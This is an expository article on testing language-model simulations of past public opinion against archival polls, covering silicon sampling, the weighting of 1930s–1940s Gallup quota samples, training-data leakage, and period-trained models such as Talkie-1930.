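# Testing language-model simulations of past public opinion against historical polls

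## Simulated respondents and the question of past opinion

Simulating past public opinion means having a language model answer survey questions as people of an earlier time would have. This appeals to historians, psychologists and political scientists because the direct record of what ordinary people thought is short and has many gaps. Regular national polling began only in the 1930s, and since then pollsters have asked some questions every year, others once, and most never. A model that could stand in for the people nobody asked would fill the missing years. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth hope such models will provide rigorous, quantifiable measures of attitudes and beliefs that reach further back in time.

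Researchers can check a model's simulations of past opinion against the many archival surveys, which are past polls whose results or individual answers survive. They can put an old question to the model, have it answer as people would have in the year of the poll, and compare its percentages with the poll's. How much a good match proves depends on how the model got its answers.

### How a model becomes a respondent

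A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that calculates how likely each possible next word of a text is, given the words before it. These likelihoods are called conditional probabilities. Developers train the network by hiding the next word of a passage, having the network predict it, and adjusting the numbers so that the real word becomes a little more probable. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes this process repeating as a window of words slides along the training text.

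At this stage, training only teaches a model to imitate text, as the AI researcher Evans points out in *Vintage Large Language Models*, so it does not reward truth. This is part of the appeal for survey work, because polls are meant to measure the views people held, including mistaken ones.

A language model's cutoff is the date after which its developers mean to include no training text. Most models are present-day models, which have a recent cutoff, and a researcher who wants answers for 1938 tells them in the instructions that it is 1938. A few groups instead build period-trained models, such as Talkie-1930, from text written only or mainly before a chosen historical date. A cutoff limits what a model can have read but doesn't place it at one moment. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) notes that Talkie-1930's texts run up to 1930 and that most of them come from earlier years.

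A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. For example, the prompt might read, "I am a 52-year-old farmer in Kansas. I go to church every week. In 1936 I voted for". The model gives some probability to "Roosevelt" and some to "Landon" as the next word, and these probabilities change if the prompt describes a steelworker in Pittsburgh instead. The researcher either reads off the probabilities or generates many answers and counts them.

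Descriptions of this kind do steer a model. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 test questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, each with a note of context, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". When they shuffled the notes so that the questions came with the wrong contexts, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The drop was largest when the model had to write a passage that suited the context. Whether a description moves the output towards what such people really thought is a separate and harder question.

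### The silicon sample

Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University systematically tested that question in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They began with the familiar complaint that language models reproduce the prejudices of the text they are trained on. They replied that a model has many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that a well-chosen prompt can elicit one group's outlook at a time.

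This suggests a way round an obvious problem, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of anybody's electorate. Write B for a person's background and V for a vote. The overall share of each vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds,

where P(B) is how common a background is and P(V | B) is how people with that background vote. Left to itself, a model uses the P(B) of its training text, which is wrong for almost any population of interest. Argyle and colleagues threw that part away and took their backgrounds from the real participants in a national survey, one simulated respondent for each human. They called the method silicon sampling, and a set of simulated respondents built to match the make-up of a real population is a silicon sample. The correction fixes the mix of people. It can't fix P(V | B), which still has to come from the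 model.

They define algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They propose four minimum criteria for it.

1. *Social science Turing test.* People cannot tell the model's answers from comparable human ones.
2. *Backward continuity.* Someone who reads an answer can work out key facts about the person described in the prompt.
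3. *Forward continuity.* The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. *Pattern correspondence.* Ideas, demographics and behaviour hang together in the answers as they do in human data.

They set no numerical pass mark, and asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

One study used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to produce lists of four words describing Republicans or Democrats, as people had done in an earlier survey. When 2,873 human judges rated the lists, they thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

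The vote study is more relevant here. It used data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, for three presidential elections. Each prompt gave up to ten facts about a respondent, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and ended with a sentence about whom the person voted for.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES respondents | Correlation between individual votes |
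|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

The correlation is tetrachoric, a version for yes-or-no variables in which 1 means perfect agreement. In a third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a 2016 respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average.

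These results are impressive for a model of that age, but they cover only GPT-3 and American party politics. They also seem less impressive as evidence that a model can simulate past opinion. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could have included commentary on who voted for whom in 2012 and 2016. Only the 2020 election came after the cutoff, and the error in the topline (the percentage of all respondents who chose each answer) was largest for that election, at six points, and in the opposite direction from the earlier errors. The criteria for algorithmic fidelity concern patterns, so a model can meet them and still get the topline wrong. Someone who wants to know how many people supported a policy in 1941 usually needs an accurate topline above all.

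The high correlation in 2020 is the best evidence that the method works past the training cutoff, and Argyle and colleagues read it that way. But the prompts stated each respondent's party and ideology, which are enough to predict most American votes. GPT-3 did badly on pure independents, especially in 2020, as one would expect if its predictions depended heavily on the party label. Argyle and colleagues answer that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but both explanations could be true.

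Later work hasn't settled how well simulated respondents match even present-day opinion. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* describes the later findings as mixed, with some studies reporting close matches and others raising real doubts. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a sympathetic paper, judges simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies. Argyle and colleagues had similarly recommended testing wording and hypotheses on a silicon sample (their word-list study cost $29) before surveying people.

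### Questioning the dead

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, a 2024 opinion piece in the journal PNAS, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues proposed training models on historical text and giving them the surveys and experiments that psychologists give to living participants. Psychologists who study how minds change over centuries cannot question people from the past, so they have had to rely on indirect traces such as divorce records, crime figures or the vocabulary of old books. The piece's examples, which Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes, are the cooperativeness of Vikings, Romans and early modern Japanese in economic games, and attitudes to gender roles among ancient Persians. Varnum and colleagues call the simulated people "faux individuals". The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* describes a doctoral project at a French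 AI institute that would estimate authoritarianism or belief in free will among "virtual ancestors".

The proposal rests on the analogy that if a model trained on text by modern people answers like modern people, one trained on text by medieval people should answer like medieval people. In the Scientific American interview *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum cited a study that reran 70 large survey experiments on simulated participants and got results that correlated at about 0.9 with the human ones. Varnum also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet given a historical model a modern survey.

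The weak point of these simulations is their source text. For most of history hardly anyone could write, and what survives comes mainly from the educated and the powerful. Varnum suggested some safeguards in the interview but called them imperfect. Researchers could use current psychological findings on social class to adjust the model, or to weight its answers, so that the elite counts for less. They could also check the answers against historical records that cover more of the population, and start with the fairly recent past, 100 or 150 years back, where the task is easier.

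Checking against other records is the most reliable of these methods, and comparison with polls is a strict form of it. The class adjustment is less reliable because it assumes that rich and poor differed in 1870 roughly as they do now, which is something a historian would want to find out. It also shares the limit of silicon sampling. Weights can give farmhands their true share of the sample, but if farmhands left few writings, the model's simulation of them is based largely on what other people wrote about them.

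### Why the past is a special case

If a simulation of present-day opinion gives odd results, researchers can check it by running the survey. They can also measure how consistent people are in their own answers. *The AI interviewer* describes how Park and colleagues built over 1,000 simulated people from long interviews with real ones. The simulated people reproduced the real participants' answers to a national survey nearly as well as the participants themselves did two weeks later. This is a useful benchmark because no simulation should be expected to match people better than they match themselves. Nobody can repeat a 1940 poll to measure how consistent its respondents were, and where no poll exists, nobody can run one now to check the simulation.

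Historical poll results have been in print for decades, so a present-day model may have been trained on the very poll it is supposed to predict. Repeating that result from the training data (recall) is not evidence that the model understands what people thought. Knowledge of later events can also affect the answers, which is called leakage. Telling the model the date is a weak defence. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* observes that a model asked to "go back" to 2005 still has its knowledge of what came afterwards, and Göttlich and colleagues compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot un-know the war. The problem is sometimes visible in the output. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) studied models writing as if from an earlier time and found disclaimers of the form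 "I am not familiar with x as of 1914" in as many as a fifth of cases for some models.

Researchers can test simulations of present-day opinion against a survey conducted after the model's training cutoff, as they did with GPT-3 and the 2020 election. Nobody can conduct new surveys of the past, and Underwood and colleagues conclude that it is too late to build a truly secret test set for past opinion.

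The main difficulty is that researchers can test a simulation only against existing polls, but they need it for years without polls. Retrodiction is estimating how people would have answered a question in a past year when it was not asked. Researchers can support such estimates only indirectly, by showing that the model did well in years with polls. This assumes that its errors are about as large in years without them, and there are good reasons to doubt that, since older surviving text is scarcer and the people who wrote it are less typical. Even Varnum's modest starting point, a century or more ago, predates regular national polls. Estimates for a three-year gap between two polls on the same question are likely to be much more reliable than estimates for 1870.

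### Texts, public debate and populations

Some of the disagreement about these models is about what people use them to claim. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) argues that historical models capture the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. It arranges the possible claims on a "validity ladder" with three levels: textual, discursive and population. The question of whether married women should have paid jobs in 1930s America can illustrate these levels.

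- A *textual* claim is about the documents: in the surviving newspapers, sentences against wives working outnumber sentences in favour.
- A *discursive* claim is about public debate: the argument that wives took jobs from men was a commonplace, and anyone who disagreed had to deal with it.
- A *population* claim is about people, including those who never wrote a line: most American adults disapproved.

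Each step up needs an extra assumption. Inferring public debate from surviving documents assumes that they resemble what circulated at the time. Inferring the population's views from that debate assumes that people who spoke in public resembled those who didn't, or that the researcher knows how they differed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people conversed with a 1930 model, therefore rejects treating such a model as a person sampled from a past population. It adds that the archive's bias can grow at each later stage, from digitisation to training.

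A poll tests only the population claim. If most newspapers in some year opposed a policy that most voters liked, a model could reflect the newspapers perfectly and still fail to match the poll, but that would be no reason to stop using it to study newspapers. Likewise, a model's success in matching texts doesn't show that it represents the population. *Chronologic* takes nearly all the correct answers to its questions from books, letters and other period writing, and it states that testing whether a model represents a random sample of people on the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which would be very difficult to construct.

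Devereaux (2026) argues in *Success Without Measure* for caution about claims to measure past minds from text. The operations that turn texts into scores also determine what evidence counts as success, so a method can meet its own standard without measuring what anyone thought. Polls offer an independent check because interviewers collected the answers directly from people. The check is no longer independent if the poll results were in the model's training data. Interviewers in the 1930s and 1940s also used their own judgment in choosing whom to interview, so their samples may not represent the public.

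## Choosing and weighting the historical polls

If a model's estimate differs from a 1940 poll by five points, either may be wrong. Researchers therefore need to know how far they can trust a poll before they use it to score the model.

### Where the polls are

Gallup asked its first official question in September 1935, according to Newport, Moore and Saad in *Long-Term Gallup Poll Trends* (1999). Elmo Roper's firm, Hadley Cantril's Office of Public Opinion Research and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) joined it over the next few years, and together the four ran more than 400 national surveys between 1936 and 1945. Most of what survives is at the Roper Center, an archive at Cornell University. The archive holds over 780,000 questions from US surveys since 1935 and more than 24,000 complete datasets, according to CoreTrustSeal's assessment of it, *Core Trustworthy Data Repositories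 Requirements* (2021).

For many old questions, only the topline results are easy to find. A complete dataset contains microdata, the answers of each respondent. With microdata, a researcher can reweight the sample, decide how to handle "don't know" answers, compare men with women, and build a silicon sample person by person, as Argyle and colleagues did.

| Series | First year | What survives | Use in a test |
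|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 1935 | Toplines from 1935, microdata from 1936 | Earliest national benchmark, with hundreds of repeated questions |
| Roper | 1935 | Toplines from 1935, microdata from 1938 | Check on Gallup in the same years |
| Cantril and NORC | Early 1940s | Microdata | Wartime and post-war policy |
| American National Election Studies (ANES) | 1948, in full from 1952 | Microdata with weights | Voting and party |
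| General Social Survey (GSS) | 1972 | Microdata with weights | Long trends in fixed wording |
| World Values Survey | 1981 | Microdata | Comparison of countries, in waves some years apart |
| International Social Survey Programme | 1985 | Microdata | The same set of questions in many countries |

NORC's *GSS Codebook Appendix R* lists the GSS questions that surveys in other countries have repeated, which helps anyone who wants to test a model outside the United States.

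The early microdata need cleaning. Berinsky, Powell and colleagues (2011), in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, report wrong codes, other errors, and codebooks that don't explain the codes for occupation or education. Cascio and Shenhav (2020), in *Supplemental Online Appendix for A Century of the American Woman Voter*, warn of stray characters in converted files. They also delete duplicate records, because Gallup sometimes entered a respondent twice as a crude form of weighting. Berinsky's team has repaired several hundred of the polls, and the project page, *Historical public opinion*, directs users to the Roper archive for the recoded files and their weights.

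### Whom the interviewers left out

Until about 1950, the American polling firms used quota samples, in which interviewers chose whom to question but had to fill set numbers for groups such as men and women. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020) describe Gallup's method in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*. The central office picked the places, which determined the mix of states, farms and cities. Each interviewer had firm quotas for men and women, looser advice to get "a good spread" of ages and occupations, and no quota for education. Interviewers included Black respondents only "as encountered", which rarely happened in the South.

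Some of the resulting skew was deliberate. Gallup wanted to predict elections, so he sampled each group in line with its usual share of the vote. He therefore under-sampled women, Black Americans and Southerners, who voted at low rates. The skew toward educated people was accidental. Interviewers preferred safe neighbourhoods and approachable people, and Berinsky and colleagues think educated people were probably more willing to talk.

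| Group | Share of adults, 1940 census | Share of Gallup's sample, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 33% |
| Black Americans | 9% | 3% |
| Southerners | 25% | 12% |
| People with no college education | about 89% | just over 70% |

By the mid-1940s Gallup had switched to interviewing equal numbers of men and women. An unweighted trend that spans the switch therefore mixes changes in opinion with a change in who answered.

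### What weights can repair

Suppose a sample is 65% male, and 30% of the men and 45% of the women support some policy. The raw topline is

0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 45 = 35.3%.

If the real population is half male and half female, a better estimate counts the sexes equally:

0.50 × 30 + 0.50 × 45 = 37.5%.

Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so a man in this sample counts as 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 of a person and a woman as 0.50/0.35 = 1.43. If the pollster switched to a quota of half men and half women, the raw topline in the trend would rise by more than two points even if nobody changed their mind.

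Cascio and Shenhav use this method with finer groups, or cells, defined by sex, race, region, schooling and birth cohort. They take population shares from the census and interpolate between census years. Researchers who know only the total for each trait can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match each total in turn, repeating until they all match. However, raking does not correct for combinations of traits. Gallup over-sampled professionals who owned telephones, and Caughey and colleagues found that polls weighted to the correct totals for professionals and for telephones still overstated telephone ownership among professionals by about 15 percentage points.

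How much weighting changes a result depends on the question. Berinsky and colleagues' weights raised the estimated share of Democrats by four points on average, because the polls had too few Southerners and most Southerners were Democrats. The weights never moved the result by more than half a point on the question of whether every able-bodied man should serve in the armed forces. The polls also had too few women, who tended to oppose the use of force while Southerners tended to favour it, so the effects of the two shortages cancelled out.

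Caughey and colleagues later built better weights, which cover 1936 to early 1953 and follow the changing population year by year. They tested their standard set on facts that had played no part in making the weights:

| | Raw polls | Weighted polls | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 54.6% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| At least some high school | 65.8% | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| At least some college | 23.0% | 20.4% | 12.4% |
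| Voted in the last presidential election | 78.5% | 75.3% | 56.4% |
| Republican share of the two-party vote | 52.3% | 49.2% | 48.4% |

The weights almost remove the error in the Republican vote, but they leave most of the error in education. (Part of the gap in turnout comes from people who claimed to have voted and hadn't.) A second set of weights corrects for education directly, but it covers fewer than half of Gallup's polls, all from after 1942. The remaining error in education may have little effect on a given question. In 1949, for example, opposition to a woman president was about nine points lower among people who had been to college than among people who hadn't finished high school. A sample with eight points too many college people would misestimate that opposition by less than one point. The effect could be larger on questions that divide the classes more sharply, such as those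 about unions or relief.

Weighting also can't add people who were never interviewed. Two-thirds of Black Americans lived in the former Confederacy in 1936, and many polls included none of them. Caughey and colleagues offer one set of weights for all adults, in which Black respondents from other regions stand in for the missing Southerners. Another set covers all adults except Southern Black people, whom the Southern states kept from voting. The silicon sample has to describe the same population as the weights, so a researcher who uses the second set has to leave Southern Black people out of the simulation.

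Historical polls are often more reliable for changes over time than for levels. Caughey and colleagues compared weighted and raw figures for party identification from 1937 to 1953 and found that the two lines rose and fell together, three to six points apart. An earlier analysis of the raw polls had concluded that the Democrats gained their lasting lead only around 1948, but the weighted figures show them ahead throughout. A model that matched the raw polls would have reproduced the trend but shown the wrong party in the majority. There is therefore a good case for testing a model on the change in survey answers between two years, as well as on single years, provided the pollster kept the same wording and quotas.

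### May a married woman earn money?

Writers on the history of women's work often quote Gallup's finding that in 1936 only 18% of Americans approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". Sources disagree on the other details. The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore* (1993), which reprints extracts from Gallup's collected volumes, gives 82% against and dates the result to November. Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women* gives 72% against, and PBS's *Women at Work* cites a poll from August. Leaving out "don't know" answers can't explain the gap between 72% and 82%, because removing the missing 10% would turn 18 and 72 into 20 and 80. One of the figures may be a misprint, and a tester would have to check the original data to find out.

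The wording also varies. In the collected volumes, the question is whether a married woman should earn money at all, while in Gallup's later accounts it is whether people approve of her earning money "in business or industry". A rural respondent could reasonably have answered the two versions differently, since a farmer's wife who sold eggs earned money but hardly in business or industry.

Polls put US approval of working wives at 22% in 1938 (Gallup), 55% in 1969 and 81% in 1998. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives?* (2017) joins such results into a single line from 1936 to 1998 and notes that the wording varies slightly among the surveys before 1972. From 1972 the line uses a single General Social Survey question, which makes those years a much better test of a simulated trend.

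The same wording can mean different things in different decades. George Gallup suggested that the Depression had lowered approval of wives working in 1936, when women would have competed with men for scarce jobs. According to PBS, people often saw a working wife as taking the job of another family's breadwinner. A model could produce the 18% figure because it links the question to unemployment or because it predicts that people in the past disapproved of anything new for women, and this poll alone isn't enough to determine which.

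Two other questions are more informative than the famous one, because a model with only a crude idea of the period would probably get both wrong. In 1937, 66% of Americans favoured women serving on juries, according to Gallup's review of its early polls. In February 1942, 78% said that women who replaced men in industry should get the same wages.

### Would you vote for a woman for president?

Smith (1975), in *A Study of Trends in the Political Role of Women, 1936-1974*, traced this question through twelve polls and six wordings. In the 1930s Gallup asked people whether they would vote for a woman "if she was qualified in every other respect", which implies that being a woman is itself a lack of qualification. By 1945 the question was about a woman who had been nominated by the party the respondent usually supported and who seemed "best qualified for the job". The table below gives Smith's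 figures for six of the polls, with the last column calculated from his shares of "no" answers.

| Date | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1937 | 33% | 63% | 4% | 34% |
| December 1945 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 38% |
| September 1949 | 50% | 47% | 4% | 52% |
| February 1955 | 52% | 44% | 4% | 54% |
| March 1969 | 54% | 39% | 7% | 58% |
| March 1974 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 80% |

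Between 1937 and 1945, the "yes" share stayed the same among all respondents (first column) but rose four points among people with an opinion (last column). A researcher whose prompt allows only "yes" or "no" has to use the last column, and would mark a model down for showing no change. If the prompt also allowed "don't know", the researcher would use the first column and mark the same model as correct. Gallup also changed the wording in those years, and probably the balance of men and women in the sample, so this pair of polls is a poor test with either column.

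The sources also give different figures for the same poll. For 1937, Smith has 33% yes and 63% no, Gallup's review has 33% and 64%, and the collected volumes have 34% and 66%, evidently excluding the undecided. For 1949, Smith has 50% yes and Gallup has 48%. Gallup says the question was first asked in 1937, but Smith lists a poll from 1936. The text of Gallup's review gives the 1937 question in a later, friendlier wording, and a footnote gives the original.

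Smith describes the trend as a staircase, with long flat stretches and two steep climbs. Testing whether a model can tell one year from another requires questions from the steep climbs. Between 1955 and 1969 the "yes" share rose by only two points, so a model asked to simulate 1957 could answer as if it were 1967 and still look accurate. Between 1969 and 1974 the share rose by 24 points, so a model that answered as if it were a few years earlier or later would be far off.

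All these figures also come from answers given to an interviewer, and people may shade such answers to look respectable. Newport and colleagues describe a team of sociologists who spent months estimating real church attendance in one Ohio county and couldn't make it match what people told pollsters. Weighting doesn't correct this kind of misreporting. A simulated respondent should be judged against what the person would have told an interviewer at the door, which may differ from what the same person wrote in a diary.

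### The smallest error to expect

Even a perfect simulation would miss the polls slightly, because each poll questioned only a sample. Suppose the true share of people who would say "yes" is P, and the model gives exactly P. If the poll is a simple random sample of n people, its result varies around P with a standard error of

s = √(P(1 − P) / n).

Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few people with large weights count for a lot. The usual correction multiplies the variance by Kish's design effect,

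D = 1 + (variance of the weights) / (average weight)²,

so that s = √(D × P(1 − P) / n). In the invented example above, D is 1.10. For Gallup's 1940 samples, correcting the imbalances in sex, region and college education gives factors of about 1.13, 1.16 and 1.17. If the three were independent, D would be about 1.5.

With P at 33% and 1,500 respondents, s is about 1.5 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. A perfect simulation would therefore miss the poll by about 1.2 points on average, and by more than 3 points about one time in twenty. Averaging the misses over a hundred questions would not lower the expected 1.2-point miss, but it would make a comparison between two models more precise.

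Three things raise the figure:

- If the researcher draws 1,500 simulated answers instead of reading off the model's probabilities, the average miss rises to about 1.5 points.
- If the test concerns the change between two polls, the sampling errors of both count, and the average miss is about 1.7 points. Two polls of a public that had not changed at all would differ by the same amount.
- If the weights leave a bias of 3 points, the average miss is about 3 points, and a larger sample doesn't help.

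These formulas assume random sampling, which quota polls did not use. Berinsky and colleagues decline to report standard errors for quota polls because too little is known about how the pollsters drew the samples. They suggest getting a rough idea of the real noise from how much something that changes slowly, such as telephone ownership, varies from one poll to the next. Smith could not find the sample sizes for the polls of 1936 to 1945 and assumed 1,400. Later probability samples are noisy too. In the 1952 ANES, 63% of people who identified with a major party were Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 67%.

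A difference of two or three points between a model's estimate and a single 1940s poll is not evidence against the model, and a smaller difference on one question is not a reason to prefer one model to another.

### A checklist for accepting a question

1. The wording and all the answer options come from the original questionnaire or dataset, not from a later summary.
2. The date is when the interviews took place, not when a newspaper printed the result.
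3. The share of "don't know" answers is available, and the model has the same options as the respondents had. Otherwise the researcher drops "don't know" on both sides.
4. Microdata and weights exist. A question with only a topline can serve as a secondary check, with a wider margin of error.
5. The weights and the silicon sample describe the same population.
6. For a trend, the wording and the type of weights are the same in every year.
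7. The sample size is available, and the difference that the researcher hopes to detect is clearly larger than the smallest expected error.
8. The right answer differs from the present-day one and from what a crude stereotype of the period would suggest.

A question that passes still needs a separate check for recall. The 1936 question about married women fails the first three conditions until someone goes back to the original data, and it does poorly on the last. The GSS version from 1972 on is much safer. The question about a woman president is usable from 1949, when the wordings become fairly similar, and the rise between 1969 and 1974 is its most useful part.

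## Choosing a model and weighing the bias of its training text

After finding a suitable poll question, a researcher has to get a model to answer as if it were the year of the poll. The simplest way is to name the date in the prompt. The researcher can also continue training an existing model on text from the period, pick a model whose training data ends before the event, or train a new model only on text from the period.

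| Way of dating the model | Cost | Years within reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the date in the prompt | Ordinary use of a present-day model | Any | Later knowledge stays in the model |
| Continue training on period text | A set of period texts and a short training run | Any year with enough surviving text | Later knowledge stays, and the model may lose ability |
| Use a model with an early enough cutoff | Little, if someone has released one | Mostly since about 2000 | Few models, most of them small |
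| Train from scratch on period text | Collecting and cleaning billions of words, then a full training run | Mostly up to 1930 | Weak models with the biases of old print |

### Naming the date

Researchers can prompt even the strongest models available to ignore later events, but Göttlich and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully remove hindsight. The strict prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tell the model that its memory ends on December 31 of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries to improve on them with a variant called recall-based prompting.

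*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what people knew before a set date. The instruction did not work. If it had, a model would have done no better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it.

The case for prompting is that the best present-day models now write convincing period prose. When Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for text from a given year, its answers read on average as if they had been written four years later. On passages that had to suit a particular kind of writer, it scored 71 on a scale where real period answers average 90. Such models are recognizable because they exaggerate. Their characters use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women are too pious. The exaggerated piety matters more for polling than the pronouns do, because a model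 that makes women too pious may also overstate how many people opposed a woman president.

Underwood and colleagues still think the first plausible historical chatbots may be models that reason about how the past differed from the present, rather than models without information about the present.

### Continuing the training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on period text, its score for resembling real period prose rose from 12 to 88 out of 100, and its score for writing passages that suited the context rose from 44 to 54. But its score for filling gaps in a text fell from 66 to 39, and its score for knowledge and inference fell from 69 to 63.

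Fine-tuning also leaves a model's later knowledge in place. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* therefore groups fine-tuned models with prompted ones, since both may carry present-day assumptions into the past. Fine-tuning is a poor choice for a survey test, because a convincing period voice makes leakage harder to notice and matters less than accurate percentages.

### Using a model that is old enough

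Argyle and colleagues used this method when they tested GPT-3 on the 2020 election. Some developers now build models with early cutoffs, mainly for finance, where a forecasting method can't be tested fairly on a model whose training text includes the outcome. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues trained one, *PIT-4B-FT*, on web text up to November 2015. A researcher could use it to repeat Argyle's 2016 test on a model whose training text predates the result. *Time Machine GPT*, by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, describes a similar series of small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022.

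These models are small, and their stated cutoffs may be wrong. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that reported and effective cutoffs differ even for mainstream models. They also list the dated models that other groups have built, but the list has a large gap. One newspaper-trained family, StoriesLM, has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but its models have about a hundredth as many parameters as Talkie-1930 and fill in missing words instead of writing answers. The families with yearly cutoffs start around 2000.

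No listed model has a training cutoff in between. The missing years include the steep rise in support for a woman president between 1969 and 1974, and the first 25 years of the General Social Survey. For those years, a researcher has to use a present-day model and specify the date in the prompt.

### Training from scratch

Training only on period text is the one method that could, in principle, keep out all later knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* calls it an "expensive, brute-force solution", but the cost varies greatly with the model's size. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) describes how one independent researcher spent about $104 training three Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918. The largest had 349 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

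The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters times the amount of training text. By that rule, Talkie-1930 took about 500 times as much computation as Kocur's three models together. At the same price per unit of computation, training it would cost about $50,000, excluding staff, failed runs and text preparation.

Period-trained models are weak because the supply of old text is limited, whatever the budget, and much of the text they train on is badly scanned. Luo and colleagues compared models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene and guessing gets 25%. Talkie-1930 scored 49.8% and the smaller TypewriterLM scored 36.1%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth of Talkie's parameters, scored 48.8%.

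Unfamiliar wording explains some of the weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the scenes in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" became "baking biscuits at the hearth", TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40% and the present-day model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. A period-trained model should therefore get a poll question in its original wording.

### Three period-trained models

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

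| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law | End of 1930 | Models free to download; training text not included at launch |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens of historical text | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | Models, text and code promised, with rules for access |
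| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's libraries | 1913 | Models and training text free to download |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff for their training text because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, about four times what they used. Willison (2026), who covered the release on a software blog, noted that both versions of the model have a permissive licence and hoped the training text would be released too.

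Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of the same size and design on recent web text, using the same amount of computation. *Time Machine Experiments* recommends this pair for closer comparisons. A researcher who asks both models the same poll question can attribute most of the difference in their answers to the training text.

Göttlich's team at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B as a family of models with five cutoffs. The project summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists the promised releases and mentions a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content.

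Luo and colleagues did the most to keep modern influences out of TypewriterLM, even building its tokenizer vocabulary from the historical corpus. Their corpus is also the narrowest of the three, since nearly all of it comes from one university's library.

### Teaching a period model to answer questions

A newly trained model, called a base model, only continues text. Given a survey question, it may produce a second question or the rest of a newspaper column instead of answering. Developers normally fix this by training it on thousands of sample conversations, but those are modern and would teach it present-day facts and manners.

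Levine and colleagues worked in three stages.

1. They took requests and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, guides to letter-writing, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and trained the base model on the pairs.
2. They had the model answer a range of made-up requests, used the present-day model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and adjusted Talkie to favour the better ones. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
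3. They trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, to smooth out what was still rough.

They concede that a modern judge shapes the model in anachronistic ways. A smaller, earlier version wrote in listicles after the second stage. If the judge preferred tolerant answers to bigoted ones, the training would have moved the model towards views that are respectable today, which would be harder to notice and worse for opinion research.

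Luo and colleagues avoided modern answers. Every response in their training set comes from a passage printed before 1914 and may use only the words of that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these responses, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the period. Luo and colleagues then trained their own period model to write more questions, which produced another 287,860 question-response pairs.

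The resulting model follows instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a smaller period model trained on freely written modern answers. This is encouraging, but GPT-1900 is a weak baseline, and a modern model still selected which pairs to keep.

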